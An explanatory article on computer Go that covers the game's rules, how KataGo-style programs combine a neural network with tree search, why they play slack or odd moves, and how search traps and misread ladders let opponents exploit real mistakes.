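# Exploitable behaviour in Go programs: odd replies to local threats and whether they can be used to win

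## Go, local threats and how a Go program chooses its move

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete for control of the board. For years computer programs played no better than a strong amateur. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, dates the change to March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The strongest program today is KataGo. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it, starting each with two extra stones on the board. He won two, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that many experts would have called even one win a success.

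Programs of this strength still answer some threats in ways that look wrong to a good human player. A program may let a group of its stones die while it plays on the far side of the board, use a move to protect stones of little value, or give stones away. Many of these moves turn out to be fine, but some are mistakes that lose a won game, and opponents have learned to provoke a few of them. To tell the good moves from the bad ones, a reader needs the rules of the game, a way to measure the value of a threat, and a fairly exact picture of how a program chooses a move.

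### Capture, life and the score

Players place stones on the intersections of the lines, called points, and the stones stay there until the opponent captures them. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, then takes all its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. Its owner can extend it to gain liberties, capture some of the stones around it, or let it be captured.

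A group becomes safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone played in one eye has no liberties, while the group still has a liberty in the other. Most rule sets forbid such a suicidal move, and where the rules allow it, the stone comes off the board. A group with only a single one-point eye can be captured, because once the opponent has filled all the outside liberties, a stone in the eye takes the last one.

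Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or a sure way of making them, and dead if it can neither make them nor escape, even while its stones are still on the board. The rules page of KataGo (2021) defines a stricter form of life: a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not remove it even by playing any number of moves in a row. Few groups are that secure in the middle of a game. Most are alive only because their owner has a good reply to each attack, and the owner must play it in time. An owner who plays elsewhere when a reply is needed can lose thirty stones that looked safe one move earlier.

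When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, they often end up in a capturing race, in which each side fills the other's liberties and the faster side wins. In a simple race, counting liberties is enough to determine the winner. If both groups have four liberties, the player who moves first wins, but a group with five liberties beats a group with four even when its owner moves second. Sometimes the two groups share their last liberties and neither side can fill one without putting itself in atari, so both survive in a standoff called seki. An error of one liberty can reverse the outcome, and the groups can be very large.

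If a player captures a single stone and the opponent can capture a single stone straight back, restoring the earlier position, the two could repeat these captures forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so the opponent has to play somewhere else first. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates any earlier position of the whole board. Tromp's *The game of Go*, which presents a short rule set widely adopted in computer Go, uses the superko rule. It also mentions a variant that forbids a repetition only when the same player would be to move, and adds that the difference hardly ever matters.

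The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under area scoring, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. Under territory scoring, each player counts the surrounded empty points and, according to the American Go Association's one-page rules, subtracts a point for each of their stones that the opponent holds prisoner. The two methods nearly always give the same result. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so White receives typically 7.5 points in compensation, called komi. A weaker player may also take handicap stones at the start. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* estimates that two of them are worth roughly 18 points.

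Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs that play under Tromp's rules usually skip this step and score the board as it stands, so a dead group still counts for its owner until the opponent captures it.

### What a threat is worth

A local threat is a move that will gain something large nearby if the opponent does not answer it there. The gain may be a capture, a kill, or a cut, which separates two groups that could otherwise connect. The simplest example is atari against a big group. Beginners learn to answer every threat, but stronger players first consider what the answer is worth, because it uses a turn. Good players often leave a local threat unanswered to take something elsewhere on the board, which is called tenuki in Japanese.

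Suppose Black threatens some white stones, and the biggest move anywhere else is in an open corner. If White answers, the stones are safe and Black takes the corner. If White takes the corner, Black carries out the threat. Either way it is then White's turn, so the two outcomes can be compared directly. White has to compare the points lost by ignoring the threat with the value of the corner, which is the difference between White getting there first and Black getting there first. If the corner is worth 15 points and ignoring the threat loses 10, White gains 5 points overall by taking the corner. If ignoring the threat loses 30, taking the corner loses 15 points overall, so White should answer.

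The subtraction is easy, but the values that go into it are hard to estimate. The loss from ignoring a threat includes everything that follows from it. For example, the lost stones may have kept two weak black groups apart, and once those groups connect, they may endanger a white group that looked settled. An unanswered threat is therefore not evidence of a mistake by itself. The mistake, if there is one, is in how the program estimated the loss. Programs also maximise the chance of winning, not the margin, so a program that is well ahead may give up points it could have kept.

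Ko threats are a special case of the same calculation. Suppose a ko is worth 20 points and Black has just captured in it. White may not recapture at once, so White makes a threat somewhere else. If that threat is worth 12 points, Black ignores it, settles the ko, and comes out 8 points better than by answering and losing the ko. If it is worth 30, Black answers. The board has now changed, so White may recapture, and Black then needs a threat. A player with many large threats can win a ko that looked lost. The threatening move may be useful only because the opponent has to deal with it. It can be a stone placed deep inside enemy territory, which will look absurd to anyone who considers only that part of the board.

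### From the board to a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*. Programs like these combine a neural network, which evaluates a single position in one pass, with a tree search, which explores possible next moves and replies.

The position enters the network as a stack of grids that mark where the stones are. Some programs supply more than that. KataGo's input also marks stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, a forced chase across the board. The network then computes

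$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a list that gives each legal move a probability of being the right one. The output $v$ is the value, an estimate of how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

KataGo's original network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, layer by layer. This suits Go, where so much depends on adjacent points, but makes it harder to relate distant parts of the board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, added layers that pool information from the whole board and gave ko as an obvious reason for needing them.

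A program could stop here and play the move with the highest policy, which is already strong play. Tree search makes it much stronger by checking where the network's initial move choices lead. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, and each playout adds one position to it. A playout starts at the top of the tree and follows moves and replies down until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program runs the network on that position and includes the resulting value in the running average of every position along the path. One playout counts as one visit to each of those positions, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches.

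Everything depends on how a playout picks its way down. At each position, it takes the move $a$ for which this sum is largest:

$$\bar{v}_a + k \, p_a \, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a}$$

- $\bar{v}_a$ is the average value of all the positions that the search has so far reached through move $a$.
- $p_a$ is the policy's probability for $a$.
- $n_a$ is the number of playouts that have already gone through $a$.
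- $n$ is the total number of playouts through all the moves from this position, which is the parent position's own visit count less the one visit that created it.
- $k$ is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. Wu used 1.1.

The first term favours moves that have led to good results in the search. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. When it is the opponent's turn, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so playouts concentrate on the replies that are worst for the program.

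A made-up example shows how the two terms combine. Suppose that after 100 playouts, move A has a policy of 0.60, 80 playouts and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a policy of 0.30, 19 playouts and an average of 0.05. Move C has a policy of 0.02 and a single playout, with a value of −0.10. The square root of 100 is 10, so A's bonus is 1.1 × 0.60 × 10 / 81, about 0.08, for a total of 0.18. B's bonus is 1.1 × 0.30 × 10 / 20, about 0.17, for a total of 0.22. C's total is 0.01. The next playout therefore goes to B, although A has the better average. If the averages did not change, B would get six playouts in a row before A's total was again the highest.

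A move that the search has never tried has no average, so the program has to assume one. Wu's rule takes the value of the parent position and subtracts 0.2 times the square root of the total policy of the moves already tried. In the example, this gives any untried move a value of about −0.10 before its bonus. A move with a policy of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01, so the search will not try it for a long time.

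A drawback of averaging is that the search responds slowly to a refutation. Suppose the search finds, deep in the tree, that the opponent can refute move A, and each new playout through A now returns −0.9. Twenty of these bring A's average from 0.10 down to −0.10. Playouts then drift towards other moves, but only after the search has used these visits on the refutation. Minimax, the older method of game search, backs up the value of the opponent's best reply instead of an average. As Plaat explains, it also tries every move, since a deep attack may hide behind a harmless-looking one, whereas Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves moves out. In Go, where a position can offer hundreds of legal moves, the selective method has worked far better.

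When the search has used up its visits, the program plays the move that received the most. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this rule, in which the program chooses move $a$ with probability proportional to $n_a^{1/\tau}$, where $n_a$ is the move's visit count and $\tau$ is a constant. Lowering $\tau$ makes the program more likely to choose the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because a move with three visits can have a high average by luck, but a move usually gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

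### Learning from its own games

The network starts with random parameters and learns by self-play, which means that it trains only on games that the program plays against itself. For each position in such a game the program runs its search and records two things. One is $\pi$, the share of playouts that each move received. The other, which it can fill in only at the end, is $z$, the result of the game. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

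$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted value and the actual result. The second penalises the difference between the policy and the search's distribution of playouts. If the policy gave a move a probability of 0.3 and the search sent 70 per cent of its playouts there, training pushes that probability towards 0.7. The last term keeps the parameters small, which helps to prevent overfitting.

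The program can improve without a teacher because search plus network usually plays better than the network alone, so the search's choices are a good target for the network. A better network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. With this training, the network learns about a kind of position only as far as such positions turn up in its own games, and the policy learns a surprising move only if the search finds it first.

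For that reason, self-play needs some deliberate randomness. In KataGo's training games, a quarter of the policy at the top of the search tree was random noise, so that unlikely moves were sometimes tried. Once such a move had received one playout, Wu made the search give it a minimum number. The program also ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns, at first with 600 playouts and later with 1,000, and used 100 to 200 on the rest. It therefore finished more games, which provided more results for training the value estimate.

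Wu's other main change, which is relevant to local fights, is that KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. A win or loss alone carries little information, since the result doesn't show which corner the network misjudged. With ownership prediction, a misjudged group produces an error at the points where it stood.

### The programs and their strength

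The 2016 program AlphaGo learned first from human experts' moves and then from self-play, according to the abstract of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and DeepMind (2017) also merged the separate policy and value networks into one. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. DeepMind never released these programs for outsiders to test, so the research on odd replies relies mostly on three open-source programs that use similar methods. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks and won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Volunteers supplied the computing time to train Leela Zero, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). KataGo, which Wu first published in 2019, surpassed ELF OpenGo's strength with about a fiftieth of the computation, and its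 later networks have had far more training.

A Go program's strength depends on the number of visits. With one visit there is no search, and the program plays straight from the policy. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the best KataGo network of 2022 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about nine games in ten. Without search it rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional, when the best human was rated 3,845. Eight playouts per move raised it to about 3,060, within the world's top 500. Above 128 playouts it was stronger than any human, and at 512 it reached roughly 4,500. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for a newer network, from December 2023.

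In practice, programs search much more than this. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the KataGo Shin faced searched 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If that figure refers to playouts, it is about 400 times the 2023 threshold. Strength grows with the logarithm of the visit count, so each additional visit adds less. By the figures Wang and colleagues use for an older KataGo network, each doubling of the visit count adds about 150 Elo points.

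These ratings are extrapolations, because nobody has played the hundreds of games between top professionals and KataGo at 64 visits that would measure the threshold directly. Wang and colleagues chained together results between programs, on the stated assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. This is probably close to true for ordinary opponents, but it fails badly for an opponent that has found a specific weakness. The same paper describes programs that beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lose to human amateurs.

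## Odd replies that cost nothing, and how to tell them from mistakes

Most of the moves that make people suspicious of a Go program come from what the program maximises or from how its search averages results, not from a specific weakness. Some are better than the moves people expected.

### Giving up points when ahead

Suppose a program is ahead and has two candidate moves. Move A settles the position and leads to a 2-point win, with a 97 per cent chance of winning. Move B keeps a fight going and leads to a 20-point win, with a 95 per cent chance. On the scale from −1 to +1, A is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 and B is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the program's training rewards only winning, it will choose A, giving up 18 points to avoid two losses in a hundred games. If A lets the opponent capture some stones while the program secures a boundary elsewhere, the program will seem to have missed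 the threat to those stones.

Some slack moves don't even make the win safer. When several moves are certain to win, they all have the value +1, so the values don't favour the one that wins by more. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, give this as the reason AlphaGo and its descendants play inferior moves in the endgame. A lead of 2.5 points can shrink to half a point without putting the win in doubt.

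KataGo also counts points. To the value of winning or losing, Wu adds a second term:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the final margin in points, $b$ is the width of the board, and $x_0$ is the margin that the network predicts when the search starts. The constant $c$ sets how much points count relative to winning, and was 0.4 for most of KataGo's original training run. The curve is steepest near the expected margin and flattens far from it, so KataGo gets credit for a few likely extra points but not much for a small chance of a hundred.

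In the example, suppose the expected margin is 10 points on a full-sized board. The second term is then about −0.10 for A and +0.12 for B, which makes the totals 0.84 and 1.02, and KataGo plays B. It would keep preferring B until B's winning chance fell to about 86 per cent. (This treats the margins as certain. KataGo averages over a predicted spread of scores, which narrows the gap somewhat here.)

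Near the expected margin, one point is worth about as much as 0.7 of a percentage point of winning chance. So KataGo still gives up points for safety, but it will give up 2 points only if that raises its winning chance by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Another reason for loose play when ahead is that KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, cuts the search to 40 per cent of the usual amount once the winning chance passes 95 per cent, so as not to keep human opponents waiting.

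Pasqualini and colleagues trained a version of Leela Zero to maximise points on a 9×9 board by predicting only the margin. After 1.4 million self-play games, it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, although it had been clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions it tried to win by more instead of playing for a narrow victory, and its attacks failed. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result. This was a single training run that stalled early, so the target may not explain all of the program's weakness, but strong programs clearly give stones away and this weak one did not.

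Slack play is harmless only if the program is right that it is ahead. A contributor to the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* argued that extra points are a buffer against a program's blind spots, and might be worth more than the winning chance given up to get them. In the cyclic attack, for example, the program rates the game as won and makes slack replies while a huge group of its stones is in danger.

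### Pointless threats when behind

In the 2016 game it lost to Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made several threats that Lee could easily answer. In *Wishful Thinking*, SmartGo developer Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161, which either lost points or used up options that AlphaGo might have needed later. Kierulf blames averaging in the search, which finds the right answer to the threat but also spends some playouts on lines where the opponent plays elsewhere and the threat works.

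With made-up numbers, suppose that a quiet move has a value of −0.90. A threat is worth −0.92 if the opponent answers it, because the exchange costs a point, and +0.80 if the opponent doesn't. If 5 per cent of the playouts leave the threat unanswered, its average is

$$0.95 \times (-0.92) + 0.05 \times 0.80 \approx -0.83$$

and the search prefers the threat. Minimax would assume the correct answer and give −0.92. More search does help, since playouts gradually concentrate on the correct answer, but the share of wrong answers has to fall to about 1.2 per cent before the quiet move comes out ahead.

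A threat can also delay a loss beyond the depth of the search. Suppose the search goes eight moves deep along some line, and a group dies on the eighth. If the program first makes a threat and the opponent answers, the group dies on the tenth move instead. The search doesn't get that far, so the network may still rate the group as alive. Another threat delays the capture by two more moves, but the program will still lose the group and will have wasted its threats.

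Programs had this trouble long before AlphaGo. Baudiš (2011) described how Monte Carlo tree search chooses badly when it is far ahead or far behind, because the differences between moves are too small to stand out from the noise. If the program loses about 98 of every 100 playouts whatever it plays, a good move may win only one more playout than a bad one. One remedy, used by SmartGo, is to adjust the komi inside the search until the game looks close. KataGo's score term helps in a similar way, since it still distinguishes a 3-point loss from a 10-point loss. By default KataGo also discards moves that only prolong a lost game, and it resigns after three turns in a row with a value below −0.90. Shin Jin-seo has said that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind.

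Pointless threats are harmless only in a game that really is lost. If the opponent could still go wrong, the program may later need a ko threat that it has already used.

### Ignored threats and early exchanges

When a program ignores a threat because another point is worth more, people who object have usually overestimated what the threat would gain. Often the threatened stones have two ways to survive, so the program can wait until the opponent blocks one and then take the other.

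DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* gives an example from the opening. When a player invades a corner at the point three lines from each edge, the textbook sequence continues with exchanges that settle the invading stones. AlphaGo skipped these exchanges. This left its stones a little less secure, but they could still escape along the side, or AlphaGo could finish the sequence later, and the opponent gained less strength on the outside. The idea drew a lot of attention from professionals, and at least one soon tried it in an official game.

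Conversely, programs also play forcing moves (threats that the opponent has to answer) earlier than a person would. Players like to keep such moves in reserve, because the exchange strengthens the opponent's stones and uses up a possible ko threat. But after a few more moves nearby, the opponent may have a better answer or be able to ignore the threat. In one game that DeepMind describes, AlphaGo made an exchange that solidified White's position but improved its own prospects elsewhere. In another, it played six stones along the second line to keep White's stones separated, although this gained only 4 points of territory and broke a well-known proverb. It went on to gain a winning advantage.

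DeepMind chose these games to show AlphaGo at its best. To decide whether a move was right, one has to test that move, because a good result does not prove that every move in the game was.

### Testing a suspicious reply

The quickest test is to have a strong program estimate the score after the suspicious move and after the best alternative. Points are a better measure than winning chances. Gomoto, a KataGo user, notes in the forum post *Score mean versus probability* that a 2-point mistake changes the winning chance by very different amounts in the opening and the endgame. Even a 10-point blunder may hardly affect the winning chance in a game that is already decided, while a single point can decide a very close endgame.

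Even the score estimate takes some care to interpret. According to a post in the thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a lead of 10 points should mean that the player is 10 points above what would make the game fair. By that measure, passing on the first move of the game would lose 13 to 15 points. But if the search already includes a loss of points for safety on the next move, the reported lead doesn't drop when that move is played. In handicap games, KataGo by default plays more safely or more aggressively depending on how much stronger or weaker the handicap implies it is, but its analysis isn't adjusted to match. The analysis may then rate as a mistake a move that the program chose because of the handicap.

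If the estimate shows a large drop, the next test is to repeat it with far more search, since evaluations can change. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the opening lines considered draws remained draws in the new edition of KataGo's 9×9 opening books, which holds about 70 per cent more data. But many of the millions of positions in the books flipped completely from winning to losing, all of them apparently deep in the variations. The announcement also describes a good way to settle a disagreement between two editions, in which Black follows the edition that favours Black, White follows the one that favours White, and play continues until it is clear which edition was wrong.

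Wu gave a similar account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The ordinary KataGo kept changing its evaluations on the 9×9 board and refuting its own play, so Wu spent a few months training a network for that board alone. Even the resulting book is not a proof. It gives many positions a winning chance of around 70 per cent. The result of any position is fixed under perfect play, so such a figure only reflects uncertainty in the program's evaluation.

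More search with the same network may also reinforce the same error, so it is worth playing the position out several times, with the program defending against an opponent who knows the refutation. A program that plays both sides may overlook the refutation for both. If the attacker captures the stones, there is no need to rely on an estimate. Repeated games are useful because KataGo chooses among its best moves with a little randomness.

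### KataGo against perfect play

An exact solver can determine the best move in some endgames. In *Analysing KataGo*, a University of Alberta study first presented in 2024, Husna and Müller (2025) used one to check KataGo's choices. The solver needs positions where safe stones divide the board into small, independent areas. It searches every line of play in each area, then calculates each move's incentive, which measures how much the move improves the position. If one move's incentive beats all the others, that move is optimal. Otherwise the solver compares the remaining candidates by minimax.

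The hardest positions were 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's 1994 book *Mathematical Go*. In each of them White moves first and can win by half a point, usually with only one or two correct first moves. Husna and Müller also used modified versions of these problems with clearer boundaries between the areas, 126 positions from games that the solver had played perfectly, and 371 positions from simplified versions of one large problem. They tested a weak and a strong KataGo network five times each. These are the average shares of wrong moves:

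| Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 60.0% | 56.4% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| 22 modified problems | 64.5% | 59.1% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| 126 perfect-game positions | 21.6% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 371 simplified positions | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The last two sets are easier partly because they often have between four and ten winning moves.

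KataGo overtakes the best humans in ordinary games at roughly a hundred visits, yet with that much search it still chose wrongly in about a quarter of the hard problems. Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network kept improving but still solved only about 60 per cent of the original and modified problems. With the strong network, accuracy rose at first and then fell again. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with deeper search. It gave both moves similarly high chances of winning, so more visits did little to separate them. In problem C.3, only one move wins. KataGo never settled on it, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further search went to a losing move.

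With 22 problems in a set, one problem changes the result by 4.5 percentage points, so the decline at deep search may be due to a few positions where KataGo is more or less guessing. The solver does prove that the errors are real. Many involve long corridors of empty points with similar values, where the network has not learned which is worth slightly more and often takes a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

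Husna and Müller also had KataGo, using the strong network with 500 visits, play against the solver. KataGo preserved its win 90.8 per cent of the time from the perfect-game positions and every time from the simplified positions.

The study also shows how common harmless slack moves are. In 345 of the simplified positions, a single incentive beat all the others. The strong network with 100 visits chose an optimal move every time, but only 73.8 per cent of its choices had the best incentive. A Go expert looking at one area of the board could fairly call the other 26 per cent inferior, though they did not worsen the result of the game.

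### When an opponent can use a mistake

An exploitable mistake must be real, meaning that it loses the game or many points. It must also be repeatable, so that an opponent can bring it about again, and punishable, so that the opponent can take advantage of it.

A slack endgame move is not a real mistake in this sense. An opponent may be able to provoke one whenever the program is ahead, gaining 2 points each time, but will still lose if the program stops giving points away when its lead is down to half a point.

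KataGo's failure in problem C.3 is a real mistake that the solver can punish, but an opponent could not make it happen repeatedly in practice, because they would have to steer a whole game towards a board where many small boundary moves balance out to within half a point. Opening mistakes are much easier to repeat. KataGo's settings include an option to avoid one corner sequence that some networks misjudge, and an opponent could aim for a sequence like that within the first few moves of every game.

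AlphaGo's pointless threats against Lee Sedol did lose points, and a program with the same flaw may make them whenever it falls far behind. But an opponent can't use them to get ahead, because the program makes them only when it is already losing.

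## How search and network miss a threat: unlikely replies, ladders and liberty shortages

A strong program usually loses a won game to a local threat only when its network misjudges the position and its search fails to correct the error. The misjudgment often causes the search to fail, because the search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine.

### How long an unlikely reply has to wait

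Suppose KataGo is considering a move on one side of the board, and the opponent has a single reply on the other side that kills a large group. Let the policy give 0.9 to some natural reply and only 0.001 to the killing one, and let the killing reply's starting value be 0.1 below the favourite's, seen from the opponent's side. By the selection formula, with the constant of 1.1 that Wu used, the search first tries the killing reply when

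$$1.1 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{n} > 0.1 + 1.1 \times 0.9 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of playouts that have continued from this position, nearly all of them through the favourite. The last term is the favourite's bonus. At 10,000 playouts the left side is 0.110 and the right side is just under that, so the killing reply gets its first playout around then.

If the policy gives the reply 0.01 instead, the reply's bonus covers the gap of 0.1 after about 83 playouts. But the favourite's own bonus is still large that early, and including it raises the wait to about 230 playouts. Because the bonus grows only with the square root of the number of playouts, a reply with a policy value ten times lower needs much more than ten times as many playouts.

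A gap of 0.1 is also fairly favourable to the reply. Under Wu's rule for untried moves, the gap is about 0.19 once the search has tried a move with a policy of 0.9, and the search tries a reply with a policy of 0.001 only after about 32,000 playouts through this position. If only a tenth of all playouts pass through it, the whole search has to be ten times as long.

After the first playout, the search depends on how the network evaluates the new position. If the network correctly evaluates the group as dead, nearly every later playout through the position follows the killing reply. If KataGo's move has averaged 0.10 over 10,000 playouts, for example, and each new playout returns −0.90, it takes about 1,100 more to bring the average down to zero. Even then, if the program plays its most visited move, another candidate would need more than 11,000 playouts to overtake KataGo's original choice.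 In matches against other programs, Wu used a different rule for the final choice, which compares cautious estimates of the moves' values and can select a move with fewer visits.

A narrow refutation is harder to find, because the danger may appear only after many exact moves. Suppose the network also evaluates the killing reply at 0.1 below the favourite. After its first playout, the reply gets only half the bonus. Its second playout comes after about 37,000 playouts in total, its third after about 80,000, and after a million it has had ten. Ten playouts can search at most ten moves deep, so they won't reach a kill that takes fifteen moves.

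Averaging also dilutes the result of a long sequence, even when the search follows it. Facebook AI (2019) said ELF OpenGo had trouble with forced sequences partly because each correct move may be likely, but the chance of picking all of them is low. If nine playouts in ten take the right move at every step, only about 4 per cent get through thirty steps. If those playouts score −0.90 and the rest score 0.10, the average is 0.06, so a losing move looks almost as good as before.

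### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman described this weakness in 2010, before anyone had combined tree search with a deep neural network. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* studied it in chess with UCT, an early form of Monte Carlo tree search. UCT had no policy to guide it and typically evaluated a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game.

Ramanujan and colleagues called a position a level-$k$ trap if a player has just made a mistake that gives the opponent a forced win in $k$ moves. A minimax search of depth $k+1$, started before the mistake, always finds such a trap. UCT found traps at level 3 but generally missed them at levels 5 and 7. In one position with a level-5 trap, it valued its preferred move at −0.056 and the losing move at −0.066, although the losing move's true value was −1. They then started UCT inside the trap, so that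 every iteration had to pass through it, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. Its estimate still stayed above −0.15. UCT spent nearly 70 per cent of its iterations searching deeper than five moves, beyond the depth of the forced win.

They thought such traps were very unlikely in Go, where territory over the whole board decides the result. Chess games can end abruptly, and about 12 per cent of the grandmaster positions they sampled after 47 moves, counting both players' moves, contained a shallow trap. But a short local sequence can also decide a game of Go if it kills a large group. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, defined a broader category that covers this case. A soft trap is a mistake after which the opponent can force a large advantage, without necessarily winning at once. They found at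 least one soft trap in 26 of 50 grandmaster games. In artificial game trees, the time UCT needed to find a hidden winning strategy grew exponentially with the depth of the strategy's critical moves, and averaging made an early wrong preference slow to correct.

UCT converges on the right answer if given unlimited time. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos that, in the worst case, the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

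Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, looked for the same weakness in ten leading Go programs of 2012 and 2013. These programs evaluated positions by simulation, playing quick and partly random moves to the end of the game. One set of 15 positions on a 9×9 board gave White two groups that a competent player could easily keep alive, but that often died in the simulations. If each group survives in 60 per cent of simulations, both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, so the program rates Black as the favourite in a position Black has lost. In a 2010 game of this type, Fuego put its chances near 50 per cent for thirty moves after its professional opponent considered the game over.

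Most of the programs failed more than half of the 15 positions, even when any estimate of up to 50 per cent for Black counted as correct. They did better when Huang and Müller added stones to make one group safe in the simulations too, because the search could often settle the other fight by itself. A second set had 33 positions with a seki. Programs with detailed Go knowledge in their simulations solved nearly all of them, but Fuego, whose simulations had no knowledge of seki, failed about half. Increasing the search from 1,000 to 128,000 playouts generally helped only a little.

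KataGo and similar programs replaced the simulations with a value network, which judges most groups far better. Search still helps in the same way, by reaching positions that the program evaluates correctly. If the network misjudges a group at every position in a line of play, searching further along that line changes little.

### How a ladder works

A ladder is one of the first tactics beginners learn. Suppose White has nearly surrounded a single black stone and puts it in atari. Black extends to the last liberty, and the two stones now have two liberties, one straight ahead and one to the side. White takes the one straight ahead, which puts Black in atari again. Black has to turn to the side, which again leaves two liberties, and White again blocks the way ahead. Each side has only one sensible move at every step, so the black stones run diagonally across the board in a staircase with white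 stones on both sides. At the edge Black runs out of room, and White captures the whole chain.

If a black stone, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the chain connects to it and gains a third liberty. White's next move no longer gives atari, and Black escapes. Black can then put two white stones in atari at once at many points along the staircase. A ladder breaker can make the first atari a serious mistake for White even from fifteen lines away, with only empty points in between.

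People read ladders easily because the moves are forced. A ladder across the whole board takes about 60 moves, but a player can follow the diagonal by eye to see which stone it meets first. Ladders also create threats that are hard to recognise. If a stone is caught in a ladder, its owner can play a ladder breaker far away that is also useful there. The opponent then has to capture the caught stone or restore the ladder, because answering the new stone only locally lets the caught stone escape.

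### Why programs misread ladders

In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Go player xela tested how Leela Zero handled ladders as its networks grew. xela gave seven networks the same corner position, with 2,000 playouts each. In one version, a ladder breaker in the opposite corner made starting the ladder a mistake. A block in the table is a pair of the network's convolutional layers.

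| Network | Blocks | Policy for the losing ladder move | Playouts given to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 |

The three medium-sized networks chose the losing move, although weaker networks had avoided it. Network 57 also favoured the ladder at first, but its search found the problem after about 500 playouts. Network 116 gave Black's escape a policy of only 6 per cent, well behind two moves in other corners, so the escape received just 34 playouts, which followed the ladder partway across the board. At that point the network's evaluation missed the ladder breaker and still gave White a 79 per cent chance of winning, so the search stopped pursuing the line.

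More search didn't reliably help. When network 45 failed to choose a ladder that worked, xela let the search run to about a million playouts. The right move got 13,831 of them and an inferior move got 967,909.

The largest network seemed to judge the ladder at a glance. But this was one common corner position, and another forum member pointed out that the network might have learned only that a stone in the far corner usually matters. Dave Sigaty then found a failure in a later network, number 266, using the version with a working ladder. White started the ladder, and Black placed a ladder breaker in the upper right. Leela Zero preferred to answer with a local move there that left the ladder broken. It spent only three of 1.3 million playouts on pulling the caught stone out. When Sigaty played that move on the board, White's estimated winning chance fell within 2,000 playouts. This is the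 neglected reply from the earlier calculation, and the position could easily arise in a real game. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position with 252 playouts.

Facebook's program had similar trouble. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tracked how it handled 100 ladder positions during training. Its error rate fluctuated, rising when they reduced the learning rate and then falling again. It still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. They suspected that convolutional networks lack a built-in way to represent ladders and memorise particular cases instead. Facebook AI said that each extra length of ladder probably needed extra training.

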